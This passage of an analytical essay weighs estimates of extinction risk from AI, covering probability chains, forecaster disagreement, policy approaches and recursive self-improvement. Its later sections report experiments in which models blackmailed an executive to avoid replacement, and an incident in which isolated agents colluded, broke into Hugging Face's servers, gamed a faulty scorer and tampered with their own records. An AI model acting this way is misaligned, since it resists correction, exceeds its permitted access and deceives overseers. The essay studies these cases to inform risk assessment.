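Twelve outside reviewers gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", and the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares some of the replies.

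| | Possible | Incentives | Alignment harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
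| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agree about when such systems will be possible. Most of the enormous gap between their overall estimates comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether damage would grow into disempowerment. Researchers can use this to decide which questions to investigate.

Two people can give the same total for very different reasons. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both say 2%, but Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070, while the reviewer is nearly sure that they will be possible but expects people to prevent serious damage. Rapid progress in AI should therefore alarm Wallace much more than the reviewer.

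The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and lower ones to the last three. Their figures imply a 10% chance of power-seeking AI causing $1 trillion of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. They disagreed with him mainly about what would happen after such damage, because they expected people to contain the problem. They were also much less sure that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, though Carlsmith regards whether it would be as largely an ethical question rather than one for forecasters.

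### Whether a long chain understates the risk

Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers gives about 0.2%, but when asked for an overall figure they said 1%. Part of the difference may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of each person's product. But critics of multiplying long chains of probabilities would also expect the product to be lower than the overall figure.

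The main example in *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which implied no more than about 2% overall. By the following March Trump had passed four stages. His chance of passing the other two was then 25% on Silver's figures but 75% on prediction markets. Silver had not allowed for how much each success would reveal about Trump's strength.

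The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose three steps all depend on whether alignment is hard, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is hard, each step has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, 20%. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, so a careless forecaster multiplies 50% by itself three times and gets 12.5%. But each step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the next step more likely. The correct probabilities for each step, given the steps before it, are 50%, 68% and 76%, and their product is 26%.

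People may also avoid giving probabilities near 100%, so every extra step lowers the total. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps. Kokotajlo's stated total is 65%, well above the 44% that his six answers imply. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the method doomed and recommends that nobody use it.

That goes too far, because if an outcome requires six things, its probability is the product of the six conditional probabilities, and anyone who estimates it directly still has to take all six into account. Carlsmith points out that a shorter argument can hide its conditions. His three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%, but this is a weak check because he had adjusted the figures to be consistent.

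There is little evidence on whether multiplying the probabilities of individual steps makes forecasts worse. niplav (2024), a blogger, had GPT-4 answer 100 forecasting questions both directly and by multiplying conditional probabilities. The multiplied forecasts did better, with an average logarithmic score of −0.206 against −0.439, where zero is perfect. However, niplav told GPT-4 to give only a number for the direct forecasts, so the multiplied forecasts may have done better simply because the model could reason in writing before answering.

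Some reviewers objected to where Carlsmith's chain begins. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. He thought many things had to go right for humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith's chain lists what must happen for a catastrophe. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland similarly said he would ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, while Carlsmith asks how humanity might fall into one. If six safeguards must all work and each has a 90% chance of working, humanity has only a 53% chance of being safe. Whether this framing is better depends on whether the world is safe until something goes wrong, which Soares and the sceptics disagree about.

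Chains can overstate the risk as well. A forecaster who leaves out a necessary step, such as the one from disempowerment to death, overestimates the probability of extinction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the related error of listing many separate routes to disaster and slightly overestimating each. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a total of about 40%, but at 1% each they give less than 10%. The routes may also share a condition. If all ten require an AI with the goal of overpowering humanity, and the chance of such an AI is 5%, the total cannot exceed 5%.

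In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a prize essay entry, Bates estimates the risk at 1.6% and objects to using averages when the steps in the argument are very uncertain. He argues that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. He may be right, but a government can't act on the most likely case alone. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%, the overall probability is 2.1%, even though the true risk is probably much lower.

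### Four factors without expert estimates

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a formula with two routes to disaster. Both require transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, to arrive (probability p₁) and take over the main decisions (p₂). The AI is then either misaligned from the start (p₃) or aligned at first, with aims that later go wrong in a way nobody can correct (p₄).

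p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. The result is about 20% if AI is certain to arrive but has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of going wrong later.

Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody has elicited expert estimates of these four factors. They made up figures to match well-known people's published totals. Carlsmith's reviewers had answered similar questions, but not these. A reader can use the formula to work out what someone would have to believe to reach 20%, but not to judge whether those beliefs are justified.

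### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, think governments should ignore all such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026), they write that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar cases for extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

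Another way to estimate a probability is to use a model we have good reason to trust. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.

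That leaves estimates based on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that forecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because it can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. This is a strong reason not to trust a forecaster's choice between 1% and one in a million.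 The argument is weaker for larger errors, because by the same formula about 10,000 forecasts could identify someone who never went below 10%, at least under the logarithmic rule.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, applied their argument to Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, which she called "a hunch with a percent sign". She also wrongly gave 2030 as the deadline for Hubinger's figure. Axios likewise told readers there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

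Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of the published figures comes from a validated method. But some steps of the argument have more evidence bearing on them than others. Researchers can measure trends in what AI systems can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of well-defined capability milestones are useful. Carlsmith's reviewers disagree most about later steps, for which these trends provide little evidence.

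### What a refusal to give numbers leaves open

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they make people accountable. It suggests tracking who predicts AI progress accurately. Readers could then give more weight to those people's judgement, but this doesn't answer the objection about rare dangers.

Officials also act on some view of the risk even if they never state one. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. Rejecting the measure as too expensive makes sense only if the risk is below about one in 8,000. An official who says the probability is unknowable and rejects the measure is acting like someone who is fairly sure the risk is small.

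Stating a risk as a number can reveal disagreements that words hide. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the instructions to Carlsmith's reviewers, says that even rough probabilities are preferable to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". Kokotajlo and Carlsmith could both have written "significant risk" and seemed to agree. Numbers can still be misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

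A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, and it isn't based on past frequencies or a validated model. They promised to defend it in a later essay, but if governments should only use forecasts that have one of those foundations, they shouldn't use this one either.

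These replies justify asking experts for probabilities and for the reasoning behind each step. They don't justify treating 10% as a measurement.

### Three ways to decide

Under the expected-value approach, a government multiplies the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it is, and chooses the policy with the highest total. Growiec and Prettner use a version of this approach. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would accept the risk only if people's well-being could rise without limit as they became richer, and even then would pay large sums to reduce it.

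That result shows what safety would be worth, but doesn't show that any particular spending would produce it. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that policy depends on how much a measure changes the risk. For asteroids, astronomers can calculate the danger if nobody intervenes and then subtract the effect of a deflection mission. AI has no clear baseline without intervention, since companies already try to make their products do what users want. Two officials who agree on a p(doom) of 10% may still disagree about whether a new law would lower it.

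A precautionary approach relies less on probability estimates, because it calls for governments to guard against a serious and plausible harm before scientists have settled how likely it is. This suits extinction, which is irreversible. But restrictions can also do serious harm, for example by delaying medical treatments or by leaving development to less careful countries. Anyone who applies the approach only to the dangers of AI is assuming that restrictions would do less harm.

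Narayanan and Kapoor propose a stricter test. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans companies from releasing their models openly, they think it owes an explanation to everyone the ban harms, and "an expert's guess was 10%" is not enough. They therefore consider reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but set aside reasons why they might understate it, since the people asking for restrictions have to justify their figures.

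This is a fair demand when the burden is heavy and the benefit speculative. But companies that build superintelligence would also impose a risk of death on people who have not accepted it. The belief that this risk is tolerable is just as controversial. If a state waits to act until every reasonable person agrees that the danger is real, it lets the least worried people decide for everyone else.

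All three approaches support cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as protecting AI companies' models from theft. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who raised the point about uncertainty would add that policies should also help if the risk is high, and a measure that helps when the risk is negligible can still be far too weak for that.

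### Whether 2% and 17% call for the same response

A reader of Hanania's article on expert disagreement argued that governments should adopt very similar policies whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because in both cases they should try to reduce it by a few orders of magnitude. If so, much of the dispute over p(doom) has no practical importance.

For some policies, it doesn't matter whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 17%. Physicists, for example, would have cancelled their collider at either figure, since its benefits are small compared with even a 2% risk to everyone. But the difference can matter when a policy has serious drawbacks. Suppose that a ten-year pause would halve the risk of extinction, but would also delay medical advances that could prevent a quarter of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. The delay would lead to 150 million deaths. The pause would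 save 80 million lives on average if the risk is 2%, and 680 million if it is 17%. On these invented figures, the pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 3.75%.

Someone who also counts future generations would probably choose the pause in both cases, because extinction would prevent billions of later lives. Whether 2% and 17% are equivalent therefore depends on what one thinks is at stake. A risk researcher quoted in Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests working out such thresholds first, since p(doom) matters only for particular decisions. Officials could then ask whether the risk is above or below 3.75%, and wouldn't need to choose between 10% and 12%.

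Critics make the opposite complaint, that if extinction is bad enough, even a tiny, unsupported probability of it would justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite loss. The same reasoning would let anyone demand a ban on anything by inventing a scenario in which it causes extinction.

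This objection works against people who treat extinction as infinitely bad. Their method doesn't give a clear answer, because someone can always invent another scenario in which the ban causes extinction. If extinction is given a finite value, tiny probabilities matter much less. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which would justify some safety spending but not ending an industry. Counting trillions of possible future lives makes tiny probabilities matter greatly again, and there is no agreed way to limit this effect.

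However, the estimates in dispute are mostly between 0.1% and 50%, and people take ordinary precautions against risks of that size. The main problem with these estimates is that they lack support. Still, critics have examined the premises of the case for AI risk for years without refuting them, so a government can reasonably give it more weight than a story somebody has just invented, which deserves almost none. It can also reasonably refuse to act as if a 10% risk had been established.

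### The burden of proof in the Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, gives no probabilities. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed.

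Under this rule, those who want to build superintelligence have to convince other scientists that it is safe, and people who fear human extinction don't have to show that extinction is likely. Drug companies must similarly show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's test instead puts the burden of proof on those who want a prohibition. The wide spread of answers in AI Impacts' surveys is therefore a reason not to impose one under their test, while the same disagreement keeps the prohibition in place under the Statement.

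The Statement's approach is easier to defend because it covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep selling less capable systems. Requiring public support also partly meets the demand for justification, although a majority can support a rule that a minority reasonably rejects.

The greatest difficulty is how anyone could meet the burden of proof. Nobody can test a superintelligence on a small part of humanity first, the way a drug company runs trials on a few hundred volunteers. If safety research needs experiments on systems close to superintelligence, a strict prohibition might prevent the work that could justify lifting it. Supporters can answer that nobody should build a technology until someone knows how to test it. This is persuasive to someone who puts the risk at 17%, but less so to someone who puts it at 0.01% and expects superintelligence to cure most diseases, so the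 choice of who bears the burden of proof still depends on the probabilities.

Consensus would not guarantee safety either. Physicists agreed that Brookhaven's collider was safe years before anyone noticed the flaw in their argument. A prohibition that ended when enough scientists said they were satisfied would depend on opinion, as a survey does. To make the condition stricter, supporters of the prohibition would have to specify what evidence the scientists must have.

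## What observed AI behaviour and feasibility studies add

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers can observe how current AI systems behave when their instructions, incentives and developers' wishes conflict. They have seen signs of the unintended aims and resistance to shutdown that premises 2 and 3 predict. How much these signs should raise estimates of extinction risk depends on how likely the same behaviour would be if the argument were wrong.

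### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment". Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless goal in a fictional company, access to the company's email, and permission to send messages unsupervised. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model used the affair to threaten him.

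Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed someone in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, no model blackmailed anyone. This comparison is more informative than the high rates because it shows that the behaviour depended on the kind of motive described in the argument for extinction. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

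The researchers had also designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they put the compromising emails where it would read them. Language models learn from many stories in which a secret revealed early is used later, and from some in which a computer refuses to be switched off. The model may have continued such a story without having any lasting aim of its own.

One result counts somewhat against that explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had been playing along, it should not have blackmailed less often when it recognised the fiction. But the researchers did not control whether the model concluded that the situation was real or a test, so something else in those runs may explain the difference. When Anthropic published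 the results, it knew of no case of such blackmail in real use.

### How far one finding should move an estimate

Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that advanced AI systems will have unintended aims and seek power to pursue them. She gives a 20% chance that this would end in extinction, so her estimate for extinction by this route is 6%. She thinks researchers who looked for blackmail of this kind would find it with a probability of 90% if AI is heading that way. If it isn't, she still thinks they would find it with a probability of 60%, because the scenario was so contrived. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5:

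3/7 × 1.5 = 4.5/7, a probability of 39%

Her estimate for extinction rises from 6% to 7.8% (39% × 20%).

If every model had refused, the probabilities of that result would have been 10% and 40%, a likelihood ratio of one quarter. Her 30% would have fallen to about 10%, and her estimate for extinction to 1.9%. She would have changed her estimates more after the refusals than she did after the blackmail, because she thought blackmail was likely whichever view was right.

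The inputs are invented, and a reader who thinks almost any language model would produce blackmail in that scenario would use a ratio close to 1. The experiment is also relevant to only one of her two figures. The other, 20%, depends on whether an AI could overpower humanity and whether it would then kill everyone, and the researchers examined neither question.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of AI agents. Some of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although this was not part of the test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

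About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test, and they worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

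The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to mislead the scorer rather than people.

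On one reading, premises 2 and 3 predict this behaviour. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but the agents pursued a passing score and, in the process, acquired access, allies and some control over the evidence about themselves. None of these was their final goal, but all of them would help with many other goals. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, so a few odd runs cannot explain the behaviour.

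The other reading is that a badly specified test rewarded cheating. Developers train agents to persist until they pass, and some of these agents could not pass honestly. Software has exploited faulty scoring rules for decades, usually without hurting anyone, and these agents did so with far better tools. Nothing METR reported suggests that they had plans for Hugging Face beyond the test or aimed to harm people.

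Both readings can be correct, since exploiting a faulty scoring rule is one way systems acquire aims their developers did not intend. The main disagreement is over how far the aim extends. Repairing the test would stop the behaviour in an agent that aims only to pass it. But if training has produced a general tendency to break rules to finish a job, the same behaviour will appear in tasks that have no scoring rule to exploit.

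METR's investigation could not settle this. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run new experiments on the main model involved, and they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to answer these questions and to check whether a developer's remedies address the cause.

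Because the incident was real, nobody can dismiss it as a story that researchers wrote for a model to complete, and it deserves a higher likelihood ratio than the blackmail experiments. The ratio still shouldn't be very high, because people who expect AI to stay controllable also expect agents to exploit bad tests. Readers should not multiply the two ratios as if the findings were independent, because developers trained both sets of models on similar text and in similar ways.

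It is also unclear how common such conduct is. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm. These incidents could be a tiny share of everything the models did, so without the total, the count is little help in judging how often they misbehave.

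### What developers say about their own models

Developers publish risk ratings for new models, usually in documents called system cards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale, which none of its models had reached before.

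These ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not what it is inclined to do. Anthropic addressed inclination in a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4. It rated the risk that the models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible".

No rating in these documents is a probability of extinction. The companies choose the thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them, and they have a commercial interest in the result. The "Critical" rating is more credible than a favourable one, because a company that wanted only to reassure its customers would be unlikely to have announced it.

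According to Scribner's summary of the *International AI Safety Report*, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause the loss of control that the report considered. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, which happened after the report appeared, showed at least crude forms of hiding their actions, evading oversight and reaching real-world systems.

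### AI that does AI research

Hubinger's ten-year estimate depends on recursive self-improvement, so it matters how much AI research is already automated. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the remaining 74%, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). On this simple model, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The 26% figure is Anthropic's own measurement, and a share of tasks completed doesn't show how important those tasks were.

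What matters more for an intelligence explosion is whether each improvement makes the next one come faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computing power. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model, acceleration sustains itself if

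a + b × c > 1

where a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, b is the effect of AI's abilities on that rate, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities. The direct effect can be weak because easy discoveries come first.

With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the total is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless a company adds researchers or computers. If AI became more useful in research and b rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12, and progress would speed up by itself. The values could change over time, so progress could start to accelerate and then stop accelerating when data or computing power ran short.

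Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results, made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9% per point and by about 4 at 15%. The estimate is consistent with Klainerman's objection that nobody has demonstrated self-sustaining improvement, but the gain per point appears to have been rising.

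Both numbers are uncertain. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's writers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warned governments to prepare for that possibility. Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic were among those who signed it. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so fully automating AI R&D could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

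Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains how Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automating AI research could make progress ten times faster than today's rate within about a year and a half. They use a measure, r, of how much progress additional research effort produces. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each advance adds enough research capacity to make the next one faster. Studies of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9. The calculation assumes that such returns would continue after full automation.

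The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work, whereas Chan and colleagues' figure assumes that people do none of it. Someone could accept both and still doubt that full automation is near, or that the returns would persist when each experiment has to wait for a free computer. Olson reports that Chan and colleagues themselves call an intelligence explosion far from certain and say that limited computing power and slow training runs are among the things that could prevent it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports that, in interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unpublished results, but they also work where people talk about this possibility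 every day.

Rapid self-improvement would matter to the argument for extinction mostly because it would leave people less time to notice and correct a problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. But rapid self-improvement would not show that the resulting systems had bad aims, so a reader who thinks alignment is easy can expect an intelligence explosion and still think extinction very unlikely.

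### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

Premise 4 of the argument, that AI could overpower humanity, and premise 6, that everyone would die, depend partly on physical facts that experts can check without waiting for better AI. A three-person team at RAND did some of this work in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

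The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Its starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this by considering three threats.

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
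- **Engineered disease.** The team considered this a plausible route to extinction. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them by other means.
- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. Deliberate large-scale use of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

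Survivors matter so much in this analysis because humanity could recover from very few people. A disease that killed 99.99% of the population would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing, and continue operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer writes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident in any of these scenarios. But he finds it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He supports safety research but opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits.

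This is the most direct evidence available on feasibility. Sceptics can point out that nuclear war, the most familiar of the three threats, would probably fall short of extinction, and that the other two would require long preparation that people might detect. People who fear extinction can reply that a team of self-described sceptics could not rule out two of the three. Neither result gives a probability of extinction, and Vermeer doubts that such predictions are much use to governments.

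The study is least informative about an AI that has already taken control. RAND's first requirement for extinction is an AI that intends to kill everyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect an indifferent AI to cause everyone's death. An AI that had run the world's industry unopposed for decades would already have most of what RAND says it needs, and would have no reason to hide. RAND also examined threats that people already understand, and a superintelligence might find another. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against extinction within ten years than against extinction later, after a takeover.

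### What would count for and against

Even the Hugging Face incident was far from causing extinction. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they broke in, though OpenAI says they went on to compromise more of its own systems. The agents worked entirely on computers that people owned, powered and repaired. By RAND's criteria, they had no objective of causing extinction, controlled no physical system that could bring it about, and could not have carried on without people. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about the last premise of the argument for extinction, though it does bear on the early ones.

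Evidence should be able to lower an estimate of the risk as well as raise it. It is easier to judge fairly when people have said beforehand what they expect the evidence to show.

| Question | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do unintended aims extend beyond tests? | A system pursues the same unintended aim in unrelated tasks where no score is at stake | Repairing faulty tests ends the misconduct, including in more capable models |
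| Can developers correct the cause? | Misconduct returns in new forms after each remedy | Investigators trace it to particular training runs, and the remedy keeps working in later models |
| Do systems resist control by people? | Systems hide their actions from people, or resist shutdown, when this doesn't help with any assigned task | Systems accept shutdown even when it costs them their goal and they have no sign of being watched |
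| Does self-improvement sustain itself? | Progress accelerates while staff and computing power stay fixed | AI does most of the research, but the pace barely rises |
| Could any route reach everyone? | Specialists find one that needs little human help and leaves no isolated survivors | The routes they examine keep failing for the same physical reason |

Some of these observations may be hard to obtain. If systems behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to, good conduct in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and it weakens further as systems get better at recognising tests. But if both good and bad behaviour were treated as signs of danger, no behaviour could count against the argument. People who expect extinction therefore need to say which good behaviour would reassure them, such as years of good conduct in ordinary work, confirmed by outside investigators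 with full access to the records. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration said that a demonstration of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. It would be worth asking them whether the events of July 2026 changed their minds.
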